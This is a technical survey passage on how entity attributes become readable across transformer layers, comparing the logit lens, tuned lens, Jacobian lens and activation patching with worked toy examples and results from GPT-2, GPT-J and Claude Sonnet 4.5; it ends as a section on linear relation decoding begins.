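# How entity attributes emerge across the layers of transformer language models: evidence from the logit lens and activation patching

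## Entities, layers and the two main methods

A large language model is a neural network that takes text and computes a probability for every token (a word or a piece of a word) that could come next. Given the prompt "The iPhone is made by", a capable model puts most of the probability on "Apple". The prompt does not contain that word, so the association must come from the network's parameters, the numbers set during training. Researchers usually write such a fact as a triple: an entity (the iPhone), a relation (made by) and an attribute (Apple). Many papers call the entity the "subject".

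An entity such as the iPhone has many attributes: it is a phone, Apple makes it, and the iPad is a related Apple product. A transformer language model computes in a stack of layers, and researchers have studied after which layer each attribute becomes retrievable. Their published answers differ, partly because they have used different methods and partly because "retrievable" can mean several different things.

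The methods come from mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out what a trained network computes internally. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan et al., 2026) divides such methods into observational techniques, which read the model's internal state without altering it, and interventional techniques, which change the state and measure how the output responds. The logit lens is the best-known observational technique, and activation patching is the best-known interventional one.

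### How a model processes a prompt

The model first splits the prompt into tokens, and a name often becomes several tokens. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, for instance, splits "Colosseum" into four. Answers are split in the same way. When the right answer is "Washington" and the model's next token is "Wash", *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) counts "Wash" as the attribute.

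Each token then becomes a vector, looked up in an embedding matrix. In the largest GPT-2 model the vocabulary has 50,257 tokens and each vector has 1,600 numbers. From here on the model holds one vector per token position, and every layer updates all of them. The vector at one position after one layer is a hidden state. A layer contains two parts, an attention sublayer and an MLP sublayer (short for multilayer perceptron), and each part computes a vector that the model adds to what was there before:

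h(i, ℓ) = h(i, ℓ−1) + a(i, ℓ) + m(i, ℓ)

Here h(i, ℓ) is the hidden state at position i after layer ℓ, a is the attention output and m is the MLP output. The hidden state at any depth is the token's embedding plus every attention and MLP output so far at that position. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. A vector that one layer adds stays in the sum until a later layer cancels it, so finding "Apple" in the state after layer 20 does not show which of the first 20 layers contributed it.

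Prediction happens at the top of the stack. The model normalises the last hidden state and multiplies it by an output matrix (the "unembedding"), which yields one score, or logit, per vocabulary token, and a softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Since the output matrix is a linear map, Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, can write each logit as a sum of contributions, one from the embedding and one from every attention head and MLP sublayer. (The normalisation complicates this slightly, because its scaling factor depends on the whole vector.)

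An attention sublayer consists of several heads. At a given position, each head scores that position and every earlier one by comparing two learned projections of their hidden states. It converts the scores into weights that add up to one, then adds a weighted mix of information from those positions to the current one. An MLP sublayer processes each position separately. It multiplies the state by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. A common interpretation treats the MLP as a memory in which each neuron responds to some pattern in the incoming state and adds a fixed vector to the stream in proportion to its response. For example, a neuron that responds to the state for "iPhone" could add a vector that raises the logit of "Apple".

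Two positions in the prompt are especially important because only attention moves information between positions. In Geva and colleagues' example, "Beats Music is owned by", the answer is again "Apple". The entity position is the last token of the name, "Music". Researchers study it because it is the only position in the name whose state can draw on the whole name; at "Beats", the text could still be about headphones. The final position is the last token of the prompt, "by", where the model produces its answer. Information about Beats Music that the layers build up at "Music" can affect the answer only if an attention head, in the same layer or a later one, moves it to a later position.

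### Why word order matters

A decoder-only transformer, the type behind GPT and Llama, applies a causal mask, which lets each position attend only to itself and earlier positions. In "The iPhone is made by", the hidden state at "iPhone" therefore depends only on the words "The iPhone". Apart from rounding differences, it is the same vector at every layer as in "The iPhone first went on sale in" or "The iPhone is on the table". If a decoder recovers "Apple" from that state, the layers below must have added it without any information about the rest of the sentence.

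In the prompt "The maker of the iPhone is", the word "maker" comes before the entity, so attention can carry it to the entity position, and the state there can depend on the relation as well as on the name. A decoder that recovers "Apple" at this position might be picking up something the model adds at every mention of the iPhone, or an answer computed for this particular question. This prompt alone is not enough to distinguish the two explanations, though a control such as "The price of the iPhone is" would help. The entity position is also directly before the final position here, and in a prompt that ends with the name the two coincide.

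There is some direct evidence that the order of subject and relation in the prompt changes experimental results. *Locating and Extracting Relational Concepts in Large Language Models* (2024) measures how strongly the subject and the relation act on the answer through the final position at each layer. Its main template puts the subject first ("Given [subject], the [relation] of this one is"), and two others put the relation first, one of them beginning "If I want to know the". With the relation first, the gap between the layers at which relation and subject take effect became much less distinct, although the sequence stayed the same. Geva and colleagues, who blocked attention instead of tracing effects, also found the same sequence under different word orders in GPT-2 and GPT-J. These results suggest that word order affects how cleanly the stages separate, but perhaps not which comes first.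 A layer number measured on one template therefore needs checking before it is applied to the other.

### The logit lens

The blogger who writes as nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens in 2020, in the post *interpreting GPT*. The idea is to take the model's own last step, which normally runs only on the final hidden state, and run it on an intermediate one:

LogitLens(h) = softmax(W_U · Norm(h))

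Norm is the model's final normalisation. LayerNorm subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift. Llama 2 and some other models leave out the subtraction. W_U is the output matrix, with one row per vocabulary token. A token's logit is the dot product of its row with the normalised state. The softmax exponentiates every logit and divides each result by the sum of all the results.

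A toy example shows the arithmetic. Its figures are invented, its hidden state has two numbers instead of thousands, its vocabulary has three tokens, and it omits normalisation.

| Token | Output row | Logit for earlier state (2, 0.5) | Probability | Logit for later state (1, 2) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| phone | (1, 0) | 2.0 | 66% | 1.0 | 17% |
| Apple | (0, 1) | 0.5 | 15% | 2.0 | 46% |
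| iPad | (0.2, 0.8) | 0.8 | 20% | 1.8 | 37% |

For the earlier state, the logit of "iPad" is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.8. Exponentiating the three logits gives 7.39, 1.65 and 2.23, which add up to 11.26, so the probability of "phone" is 7.39 / 11.26, or 66%. (The percentages in the column add up to 101 because of rounding.) The same calculation for the later state gives "Apple" the highest probability.

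A token's probability and rank can fall while the information behind it stays the same, because softmax probabilities also depend on the logits of other tokens. If the first number of the later state had stayed at 2, making the state (2, 2), the logit of "phone" would not have changed, but all three logits would equal 2 and the probability of "phone" would still have dropped from 66% to 33%. The table therefore does not quite show that the model first determines the category and then moves on to the company. Similarly, nothing in the toy state represents the iPad in particular. The probability of "iPad" rises to 37% because its output row points in nearly the same direction as the row for "Apple". A related product may appear in a real logit lens plot because of the same kind of overlap.

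It is not obvious why the logit lens gives sensible output. A network that rotated its vectors arbitrarily at every layer could compute the same function as GPT-2 and preserve all the information, but decoding its intermediate states with the output matrix would produce gibberish. *interpreting GPT* offers two reasons why this does not happen. Each layer adds to its input instead of replacing it, which tends to keep one coordinate system throughout, and the usual penalty on large weights favours many small changes over a few abrupt ones. These tendencies do not guarantee that the lens will work, and it does fail on some models.

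The post also warns that the lens captures only part of what a hidden state contains. At the entity position, the lens still estimates the next token, which need not be an attribute of the entity. The high-scoring tokens that Geva and colleagues list for "Iron Man" in GPT-2 include "Marvel", "Stark" and "armor", but also "3" and "2", which look very much like sequel numbers. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) adds that interpretations based on such projections are correlational. A token can score highly in a state that the rest of the network never uses.

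### Activation patching

Activation patching tests for an effect directly. The experimenter picks two prompts that differ in one respect and lead to different answers, say "The iPhone is made by" (Apple) and "The Galaxy is made by" (Samsung), and runs the model three times:

1. The clean run processes the iPhone prompt, and the experimenter saves its hidden states.
2. The corrupted run processes the Galaxy prompt. When the second prompt is a sensible sentence with its own answer, as here, it is also a counterfactual run.
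3. The patched run processes the Galaxy prompt again, but at one chosen layer and position the experimenter swaps in the saved state from the iPhone run. The remaining layers then compute as usual.

If the patched run's output moves towards "Apple", the swapped state carried information that distinguishes the iPhone from the Galaxy and that later layers could use. Repeating the patched run for each layer and position produces a map of these effects.

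Experimenters can swap a whole hidden state or only one of the vectors that go into it, such as the output of a single MLP sublayer. A whole state contains everything the layers have accumulated up to that point, so swapping it helps test whether the information is present by a given layer. Swapping a single output helps estimate how much that layer contributes. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, recommend starting with whole states and then moving to smaller components.

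The procedure above, called denoising, puts a clean state into a corrupted run to see whether this restores the behaviour. The reverse, noising, puts a corrupted state into a clean run to see whether this disrupts the behaviour. The two can give very different results. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with two components, A and B, that feed a third. If the third needs both inputs, restoring only A does not recover the behaviour, because B is still corrupted, but corrupting A alone breaks it. If either input is enough, restoring A recovers the behaviour, and corrupting A has no effect because B is still intact. Real networks contain such backups, so if noising at the entity position has no effect, the state there could be irrelevant, or another position could carry the same information.

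Experimenters usually score the outcome on a logit difference, here the logit of "Apple" minus the logit of "Samsung", and rescale it so that 0 stands for the corrupted run and 1 for the clean one:

recovery = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

Suppose the difference is 4 in the clean run, −2 in the corrupted run and 2.5 in the patched run. Recovery is then (2.5 + 2) / (4 + 2) = 4.5 / 6 = 0.75, so the swapped state restores three quarters of the gap between the corrupted and clean runs. Scores usually fall between 0 and 1, but they can fall outside that range.

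### How the corruption and the metric change the result

A patching experiment can only find components that handle the difference between its two prompts. In Heimersheim and Nanda's example, patching activations from a prompt about the Louvre into one about the Colosseum locates the processing of the landmark. If both prompts name the Colosseum, but one ends in "the city of" and the other in "the country of", patching locates the components that select one attribute over another. Similarly, the iPhone and the Galaxy are both phones, so patching between them cannot show where the model handles the category, even if the category is important to the computation. That would require a different kind of entity, such as a car. The layers found for "company" and "category" therefore come from experiments with different prompt pairs, which may explain some of the gap between them.

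Instead of using a second prompt, some researchers ablate an activation by setting it to zero or to its average over many inputs. Others corrupt the prompt by adding random Gaussian noise to the embeddings of the entity's tokens and then restore states one at a time, as in the original causal tracing experiments on factual recall. A common worry is that the network then operates on vectors unlike any that occurred in training. This can happen even with an average. If the usual values of an activation lie around a circle, their mean falls near the center, far from all of them.

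Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, measured how much the choice matters. For factual recall, they built 145 pairs of prompts and tested GPT-2 XL, restoring the outputs of five adjacent MLP sublayers at a time at the last token of the entity's name. The effects formed a clear peak over a band of layers with Gaussian noise, but the peak was hardly noticeable with token replacement, where one entity stands in for another as in the Galaxy example. Across window sizes, the peak was two to five times higher under noise. They do not conclude that the noise results are illusory, and in some arithmetic tasks on GPT-J they found the sharper peak under token replacement. GPT-2 XL answered only 49% of the prompts in this dataset correctly, whereas Geva and colleagues kept only queries that their models got right.

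Their case against noise rests more on a different task, in which GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to". Certain attention heads copy the right name to the output, and over 500 clean prompts they gave "Mary" an average attention weight of 0.58. Token replacement preserved this pattern but swapped the names' roles. Under noise, the heads split their attention between the two names, with weights of 0.26 and 0.21. The noise had therefore removed the information about the names and also disrupted the mechanism that normally uses it, which makes a failed restoration hard to interpret. Zhang and Nanda recommend token replacement where possible, but it requires a substitute with the same number of tokens, and some names have no good one.

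The width of the patch also affects the result. Restoring a window of 3, 5 or 10 adjacent MLP sublayers together gave a peak 1.40, 1.75 or 1.59 times as high, respectively, as the sum of the effects of patching the same sublayers one at a time. When a windowed plot shows a peak at one layer, the peak reflects the effect of restoring the whole window.

The choice of metric alone can change the measured recovery. If "Apple" and "Samsung" are the only possible answers in the invented example, logit differences of 4, −2 and 2.5 correspond to probabilities for "Apple" of 98%, 12% and 92%. The same patch then gives a recovery of about 0.93 on probabilities and 0.75 on the logit difference. Probability changes steeply with the logit difference when the two answers are close, but barely changes when one is far ahead. According to Heimersheim and Nanda, adding 2 to a logit can raise the probability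 by 1 percentage point or 40, depending on the starting point. Curves drawn in probabilities therefore tend to show more sudden transitions than the underlying computation contains.

The metric also affects which position looks important. In Zhang and Nanda's GPT-2 XL experiments with token replacement, the total effect at the last token of the name was 4.33 times that at the middle tokens when measured by probability, but only 1.22 times when measured by logit difference. With noise, the ratios were 1.74 for probability and 0.77 for logit difference, so the middle tokens had the larger total effect on logit difference. Studies that look only at the last token of the name may therefore miss important effects.

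Both papers recommend the logit difference, because it changes roughly in proportion to what each component adds and is unaffected by anything that raises both answers' logits equally. But a patch that merely damages the model will lower the logit of "Samsung", the corrupted run's top answer, which improves the difference even though the logit of "Apple" has not risen. For this reason, Heimersheim and Nanda advise checking the two logits separately.

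### Three senses of "retrievable"

An attribute is readable in a hidden state if some decoder can recover it from that state, whether or not the model uses it. Geva and colleagues applied GPT-J's output matrix to the state at the end of the name "Chromecast" and found "device", "HDMI", "USB" and "Google" among the top tokens, so the product's category and maker are both readable there. A trained classifier could also show this. Ferrando and colleagues caution that a classifier's high accuracy is not evidence that the model relies on the information, and Rai and colleagues give the same caution about the logit lens.

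A state is sufficient if the rest of the model can produce the attribute from it without further processing at that position. To test this for "The iPhone is made by", one would freeze the state at "iPhone" after some layer and let the other positions update as normal. If the model still outputs "Apple", the frozen state was sufficient. A state may be sufficient without being readable, since attention heads can extract an attribute even when the output matrix does not turn the state into the right token. Heimersheim and Nanda use "sufficient" more broadly, for any activation that restores the clean behaviour when patched into a corrupted run. In their test, later layers can keep processing the patched position, so a state can pass at a much earlier layer than it would in the freezing test.

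A state is controlling if replacing it switches the model's answer. Lincroft and colleagues give an example in a demonstration of their software. They took the state at "Tower" from a prompt about the Eiffel Tower and placed it, at the same layer, in a run on "The Colosseum is in the city of". The answer changed from "Rome" to "Paris", although the logit lens had ranked "France" first in the inserted state and "Paris" only third. This is a single example chosen for illustration, but it shows how the logit lens and activation patching can appear to disagree about the same vector without either being wrong.

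Each property trivially holds or fails at some layers. Replacing the embeddings of "iPhone" with those of "Galaxy" before the first layer will switch the answer, because it amounts to typing a different prompt. The entity's state is therefore controlling before the network has retrieved anything. After the last layer, replacing the state at "iPhone" cannot change the answer if "made by" follows it in the prompt, because no attention sublayer remains to carry the change to the final position. The attribute may still be readable at "iPhone". The state is also trivially sufficient after the last layer, because freezing it then skips no processing. The informative quantities at the entity position are thus the first layer at which the state is sufficient and the last at which it is controlling.

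The second of these is reversed at the final position. Replacing the state after the last layer always switches the answer, because the prediction is computed directly from that state, so the layer to look for is the first at which a replacement succeeds. *Relation Before Entity* (2026) looks for this kind of onset, asking when relation and entity signals each become "generation-controlling at the final token". The onset depends on how large an effect must be to count, and the paper checks its result at thresholds from 0.2 to 0.5.

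## What the logit lens shows at each layer of an entity's name

### The first readings of GPT-2

The earliest detailed logit lens readings come from GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers. In *interpreting GPT* (2020), nostalgebraist applied the lens to a passage from the abstract of the GPT-3 paper. In very early layers the top token was sometimes nonsense. A little later it tended to be a shallow guess, with the right part of speech or register but little else, and by the middle of the network it was often close to the model's final guess. After "We train GPT-3, an aut", for example, the top token was first "oreceptor" and later the correct "oregressive". After "model with 175", it was "million" before the model's final prediction, a comma (the correct word was "billion").

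These are all guesses about the next token. A vector starts out as the embedding of one token and has to become a prediction of the token after it 48 layers later. The input token dropped out of the top guesses after a single layer, though it often still ranked in the hundreds or low thousands in a vocabulary of about 50,000. nostalgebraist had expected a gradual change, with the early layers looking mostly like the input and the late layers mostly like the output.

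One test showed how much the lens can miss. The prompt used the phrase "when people say plasma" and then repeated it up to "say", making "plasma" the obvious next word. GPT-2 predicted it correctly, but "plasma" ranked low in the lens's output until the last few layers. The model must have carried the word in some form through all the earlier layers.

In "The iPhone is made by", a perfect next-word prediction at "iPhone" would be "is", so there is no particular reason to expect the logit lens to return "Apple" there. Only experiments can show how often attributes score highly at a name anyway.

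### Counting attributes at the entity position

Geva and colleagues defined the attributes rate of a hidden state as the share of its top 50 logit lens tokens that belong to a set of candidate attributes for the entity. To build this set, they retrieved 100 paragraphs per entity from the English Wikipedia with a standard keyword search algorithm and kept those in which the name appeared verbatim, either in the text or in the title of the page or section. That left 58 paragraphs per entity on average for GPT-2 XL and 54 for GPT-J. They split these into tokens and removed duplicates, common words and anything shorter than three characters, which left about 1,150 candidate attributes per entity for GPT-2 XL and 1,070 for GPT-J.

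They measured the rate at every layer for 1,209 prompts in GPT-2 XL and 1,199 in GPT-J, which has 28 layers. At the last token of the name, the rate rose throughout the network and came close to 50%, or about 25 of the top 50 tokens. In the middle and upper layers, it was well above the rate at the first token of the name, the token after the name and the end of the prompt. Blocking attention from the final position to the name also harms the prediction most at roughly these layers.

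Some matches would occur without any recall of facts. The candidate set covers about 2% of GPT-2's vocabulary, so a randomly drawn token would match about 2% of the time. The raw embeddings of the name's tokens match more often. Geva and colleagues found rates of 19.3% in GPT-2 XL and 28.6% in GPT-J for whichever token of the name scored highest, but only 4.1% and 11.5% for the average of the name's embeddings. The candidate set also contains the name's own tokens, because it is drawn from paragraphs that mention the entity. When "iPod" scores highly at the end of "iPod Classic", it counts as an attribute, although the model could have copied it from the previous word.

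The measure also counts any word that Wikipedia uses near the name, so it cannot separate the entity's category from its maker or give a layer for either. It pools prompts that put the relation after the entity with prompts that put it before, such as "The headquarter of WWE is in", where the state at the name can already reflect the relation.

Geva and colleagues raise a more basic worry. The lens approximates the contents of a hidden state less well in early layers, so the curve could rise because the lens improves and not because the model adds attributes. They consider this unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the rate is low at the embeddings and still increases in the last few layers, where the approximation is better. The low rate at the embeddings is stronger evidence than it may look. GPT-2 uses the same matrix to embed tokens and to score them, so the lens has the right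 coordinates at the bottom of the network as well as at the top. This supports an overall increase between the two ends, but it is much weaker evidence about the layers in between, which are the ones that matter for determining where an attribute first appears.

### Cancelling the updates of early layers

To find out which parts of the network add the attributes, Geva and colleagues zeroed either the MLP or the attention sublayers' updates to the name's last token, ten consecutive layers at a time. They then measured the attributes rate at a later layer where it is normally high (layer 40 in GPT-2 XL, layer 22 in GPT-J).

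In GPT-2 XL, cancelling the early MLP updates reduced the rate of matching tokens at layer 40 by about 88% on average. Cancelling attention updates reduced it by less than 30%. Results were similar in GPT-J and at other layers of GPT-2 XL. The enrichment of the name therefore seems to depend mainly on early MLP sublayers.

This is better evidence than the curve alone because it involves an intervention, but the outcome is still measured with the lens. Removing ten layers of MLP output could change the hidden state so much that the lens returns noise, and the attributes rate would then fall even if some of the information survived. The contrast with attention makes this less of a concern, although attention updates may be smaller or easier to do without.

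The individual MLP neurons point in the same direction. The output matrix can also turn the fixed vector that a neuron adds into a list of tokens. Among the neurons that contributed most in the first 20 layers of GPT-2 XL, Geva and colleagues picked out by hand some that matched the entity:

- For United Launch Alliance, a neuron in layer 1 promoted "aircraft", "rockets" and "aerospace".
- For the video game Yakuza 2, a neuron in layer 2 promoted "Arcade", "multiplayer" and "Sega", the game's publisher.
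- For Beats Music, a neuron in layer 20 promoted "Apple", "iPod" and "software".

They did not measure how common such neurons are, but the Yakuza example shows that an early layer can push towards both a company and a category with the same vector.

### Which attributes appear

Geva and colleagues also list some of the top tokens for six entities, at layer 40 of GPT-2 XL and layer 22 of GPT-J. Sorted by type, a selection looks like this:

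| Entity | Model | Category or field | Organisation | Related works, products, people and places |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iron Man | GPT-2 XL | comics | Marvel | Ultron, Avenger, Tony, Stark |
| Sukarno | GPT-2 XL | government | none | Indonesia, Jakarta, Thailand, Bangkok |
| Roman Republic | GPT-2 XL | none | none | Rome, Augustus, Caesar |
| Ferruccio Busoni | GPT-J | music, piano, composition | none | none |
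| Joe Montana | GPT-J | football, quarterback | NFL | none |
| Chromecast | GPT-J | device, technology | Google | Android |

All three types of attribute can appear in the same state, but not every token is correct. The lens seems to find related words more reliably than correct facts. The tokens for Sukarno, the first president of Indonesia, include "Indonesia" and "Jakarta", which are attributes, but also "Thailand" and "Bangkok", which are only related places. At layer 40 of GPT-2 XL, the list for the ice hockey player Mark Messier includes the Canucks and the Oilers, for whom he played, but also the Islanders and the Leafs, for whom he did not.

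For the iPod Classic, the paper lists tokens at three layers of each model, after filtering out common words and word fragments. The table below also leaves out "iPod", which is part of the name.

| Model and layer | Category or field | Maker | Related products | Possible continuations of the name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, 25 | speakers | none | none | Edition, Series, Mini, XL |
| GPT-2 XL, 35 | speaker, Bluetooth | Apple | iPhone, iOS | Mini, Edition |
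| GPT-2 XL, 40 | headphones, audio | Apple | iPhone, iOS | none |
| GPT-J, 13 | device, music | Apple | iPhone | Series |
| GPT-J, 17 | device, music | none | none | Series |
| GPT-J, 22 | music, Audio | Apple | iPhone | Series |

In GPT-2 XL, the category may seem to emerge before the maker. In GPT-J, "device", "Apple" and "iPhone" are all present at the first layer shown, but "Apple" and "iPhone" are missing from the list at layer 17 and back at layer 22. Other words, such as "style" and "design", probably outscored them for a while, since GPT-J is unlikely to have erased the maker and retrieved it again within nine layers. The first layer at which a token enters a list of this length is therefore a poor estimate of when the model retrieved the attribute.

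### Why the lens can miss or misdate an attribute

The logit lens treats the layers after the one it reads as if they added nothing. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) identify two problems with this in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*. First, later layers may add a vector that is far from zero on average, in which case the lens gives the final normalisation and output matrix states unlike any they normally receive. Second, the model may represent the same feature along different directions at different depths. In Pythia 12B, a 12-billion-parameter model, the pattern of variation among hidden states changed steadily from layer to layer. A few dimensions with extremely high variance added to the problem, because they are spread unevenly across layers and can dominate a reading.

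Drift usually makes an attribute appear in the lens later than the model stores it. If layer 12 stores "Apple" along a direction that only later layers turn towards the output row for "Apple", the attribute will appear at the layer where the turn is complete. On some models the delay covers most of the network. In an example from GPT-Neo-2.7B, Belrose and colleagues got no interpretable predictions before layer 21, even with a version of the lens that keeps the last layer. On BLOOM and OPT 125M, the top token in more than half the layers was often the input token itself, so a blank result at an entity's name in those two models is hardly evidence that the attribute is absent.

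The lens also favours some tokens regardless of context. To measure this, Belrose and colleagues averaged the lens's probabilities over a large sample of text and compared the result with the average of the model's real predictions. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, these averages differed by 4 to 5 bits of KL divergence (a measure of how much two distributions differ) at most layers. By comparison, the final predictions of a 160-million-parameter Pythia model differed from those of the 12-billion-parameter version by 0.0068 bits.

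Part of this preference may be for common words. In an informal test on GPT-2 small, the constant that the lens adds to each token's logit, regardless of the hidden state, had a correlation of about 0.66 with the logarithm of the token's frequency. A common word such as "music" therefore needs less support from the hidden state to reach the top 50 than a rare one such as "Canucks". Category words are often more common than the names of companies or products, so frequency alone could make categories appear first. Raw lens ranks can't establish the order without a check for this effect, such as comparing each token's score with its average score over unrelated names.

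The lens is also limited because it scores single tokens. If an attribute's name takes several tokens, the lens can show only the pieces, and the first piece may be hard to recognise because many other words share it. Such an attribute will seem to emerge late or not at all. If "phone" is one token and the manufacturer's name is three, a gap of several layers between them may reflect only how the tokenizer splits the words.

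Next-token prediction distorts when attributes appear among the top tokens. At layer 25 of GPT-2 XL, the top tokens for Mark Messier include "Jr" and "Sr", which can follow a man's name, and the early list for the iPod Classic is full of words that could extend a product name. These tokens take up places that attributes might otherwise have held, so an attribute enters the list later or drops out sooner. A word that is both an attribute and a plausible continuation can appear too soon. For example, "Stark" after "Iron Man" might reflect a fact about the character or just a common sequence of words.

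### The tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues' own correction was the tuned lens, which adds a learned translation for each layer:

TunedLens(h) = LogitLens(A(ℓ) · h + b(ℓ))

The matrix A(ℓ) changes the coordinates of the state at layer ℓ, and the vector b(ℓ) represents what later layers add on average. Training adjusts both so that the output matches the model's final prediction as closely as possible, while the model stays fixed. On models of up to 20 billion parameters, the tuned lens predicted the next token better than the logit lens and had much less bias. In the GPT-Neo example, it gave sensible predictions at layers where the logit lens gave none.

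However, the tuned lens is trained to match the model's final prediction, which is a problem for finding the layer where an attribute emerges. The lens can learn to supply information that the model has not yet computed. Suppose the state at some layer holds only the identity of the iPhone. If "Apple" often follows such states, the lens can learn to output "Apple" from the identity alone, and the attribute will appear at an earlier layer than the one where the model retrieves it. At the name itself, the attribute may not appear at all, because the best prediction after "iPhone" is usually a word like "is".

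Later evidence from Claude Sonnet 4.5 supports the first concern. On a question whose answer was "red" and whose intermediate step was "Mars", the tuned lens returned "red" from just over a third of the way up the network and ranked "Mars" below it. In the first third, its learned matrix barely changed the logit lens directions, and nearly all of its improvement in prediction over the logit lens came from b(ℓ), which is the same for every input.

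### The Jacobian lens

That comparison comes from Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a paper from Anthropic that introduces a different correction. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, also multiplies the hidden state by a matrix before decoding it. But instead of training the matrix to predict the output, they calculate it from the effect of small changes:

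J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(i′, final) / ∂h(i, ℓ), over prompts, positions i and positions i′ ≥ i

JLens(h) = softmax(W_U · Norm(J(ℓ) · h))

The derivative, a matrix called the Jacobian, describes how a tiny change to the state at position i and layer ℓ would alter the final state at that position or a later one. Gurnee and colleagues average it over 1,000 text samples of 128 tokens. If J(ℓ) is the identity matrix, the formula reduces to the logit lens.

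In the toy vocabulary from the logit lens example, "phone" has the output row (1, 0) and "Apple" has (0, 1). Suppose an early layer stores the maker in the first coordinate and later layers move that value to the second, so that an early state of (2, 0) becomes (0, 2) at the end. The logit lens applied to (2, 0) gives "phone" a logit of 2 and "Apple" a logit of 0. The matrix J(ℓ), which has rows (0, 0) and (1, 1), turns the early state into (0, 2), which gives "Apple" a logit of 2 and "phone" a logit of 0. In a real network the later layers are not linear, and J(ℓ) captures only their average effect.

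The J-lens is better suited to an entity's name than the logit lens for two reasons. It includes effects on later positions, so a word can score highly without being a likely next token. It also considers only tiny changes, so its output largely excludes what later layers would compute. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, a public review that Anthropic invited, illustrates the first point with "Michael Jordan plays the sport of". At "Jordan", the model looks up "basketball" and other facts, such as "Chicago", before it has any information about which one will be relevant. "Basketball" is an unlikely next word there but a plausible later one. According to the review, allowing for later tokens accounts for most of the J-lens's measured advantage over the logit lens.

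The J-lens improves on the logit lens mainly in the middle layers. Gurnee and colleagues renumber the layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 0 to 100. On the Mars question, the J-lens returned "color", then "Mars", then "red". The logit lens returned "Mars" and "red" in the upper layers, but only fragments such as "vah" and "valea" below layer 58. On each of six sets of prompts with a known intermediate concept, the J-lens recovered more of the concepts than the logit lens, although its lead was modest on multi-step factual questions, the set most similar to attribute recall. *J-Space* (2026), an explanatory article, gives an example from the open model Gemma 3 4B, which has 34 layers. With the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has", the J-lens showed "spiders" from layer 21, whereas the logit lens showed "spider" only after layer 26. This is only one prompt, and both lenses read its last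 token, but it suggests how far the choice of decoder can shift the layer at which a concept seems to emerge.

When Sonnet 4.5 had processed only the word "shark" in a list, the J-lens at layer 79 returned "whale", "fish" and "ocean". Geva and colleagues found the same mixture of category and related words in much smaller models.

In roughly the first third of the network, J-lens readings are noise. Either the model has nothing there that a word could express, or the lens cannot detect it. To help decide between these explanations, Gurnee and colleagues blended the embeddings of two country names in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___" and tracked the state at that position without the lens. In early layers, the state varied smoothly with the proportions of the blend. From about layer 38, where J-lens readings also become coherent, it switched sharply from one country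 to the other. The model's processing therefore does change around that depth, but earlier layers could still hold attributes, since the model might add facts about a country before its state fully represents one country.

Attempts to reproduce the method have had mixed results. The informal GPT-2 test that measured the frequency effect also compared how highly the J-lens and the logit lens ranked the model's own next token. The J-lens did worse at all 11 layers of GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 layers of GPT-2 medium. Sample size is probably not the main explanation, because refitting on 150 sequences instead of the original 30 changed little, and Gurnee and colleagues report that as few as 10 are enough on Sonnet 4.5. The choice of measure matters more, since the J-lens was also the worst of the three lenses at predicting the next token in Gurnee and colleagues' own comparison. But in the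 GPT-2 test the J-lens also did worse on tokens further ahead, where it ought to do better. That result is harder to dismiss, though the test did not check whether the lens recovers unspoken attributes, and the logit lens works unusually well on GPT-2.

The invited review reports a more favourable replication on Qwen 3.6 27B, using a J-lens fitted on 25 prompts. Its author says the core claims held up. Results for multilingual prompts and misspelled words replicated, but those for poetry and arithmetic did not, perhaps because of experimental error or a weaker model. Multi-step factual recall partly failed to replicate. Swapping the lens direction for the intermediate concept (France, say) changed the answer, but swapping the direction for the answer itself (Paris) always worked better. The author suspects that pairs like France and Paris are so closely related in the model's vectors that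 swapping one partly swaps the other. This is a significant caveat for studying entity attributes, because a high score for "Apple" at "iPhone" could also come from general relatedness rather than a stored fact about who makes the phone.

### What a reading at the name can establish

A lens reading is most informative when a specific attribute scores highly at the name but poorly at comparable names, before the prompt has mentioned the relation. For example, "Google" might score highly at "Chromecast" but not at "iPod". The attribute is then readable at that layer, though it may have become readable earlier. Geva and colleagues' cancellation experiment shows that early MLP sublayers contribute much of what makes attributes readable, at least in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J.

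An attribute's absence from the top logit lens tokens supports much weaker conclusions than its presence. Geva and colleagues examined cases in which the correct answer was the top token in an attention sublayer's output at the final position. In the state at the entity's name, that answer had an average rank of 999.5. A few very poor ranks could inflate that average, but many correct answers must have ranked far outside the top 50 tokens that the attributes rate considers.

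A high score also doesn't mean that the model uses the attribute. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in Spanish and other languages without naming the language. The language's name appeared in the J-lens about equally often whatever the task. They then swapped the lens direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French". When asked which language a Spanish passage was in, the model now answered French, and when asked for a famous author who wrote in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But when the task was to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The swap showed that answering the questions depended on the lens direction and continuing the passage did not, a difference that the lens readings alone did not reveal.

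## What other decoders can read at each layer

The logit lens scores every hidden state for the next token, whichever attribute a researcher is looking for. A decoder built for one relation extracts only that attribute, such as a product's maker or an athlete's sport. Other methods insert the hidden state into a new prompt and have the model generate text from it. Both kinds of decoder recover attributes that the logit lens misses, sometimes from much earlier layers. But they also add information of their own, which makes it harder to tell what the state contained.

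### A linear map for each relation

Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues built the best-known decoder of this kind in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models* (2023) and tested it on GPT-J, GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-13B. These models are now old, but later studies still use the paper's dataset or compare their results with its method.

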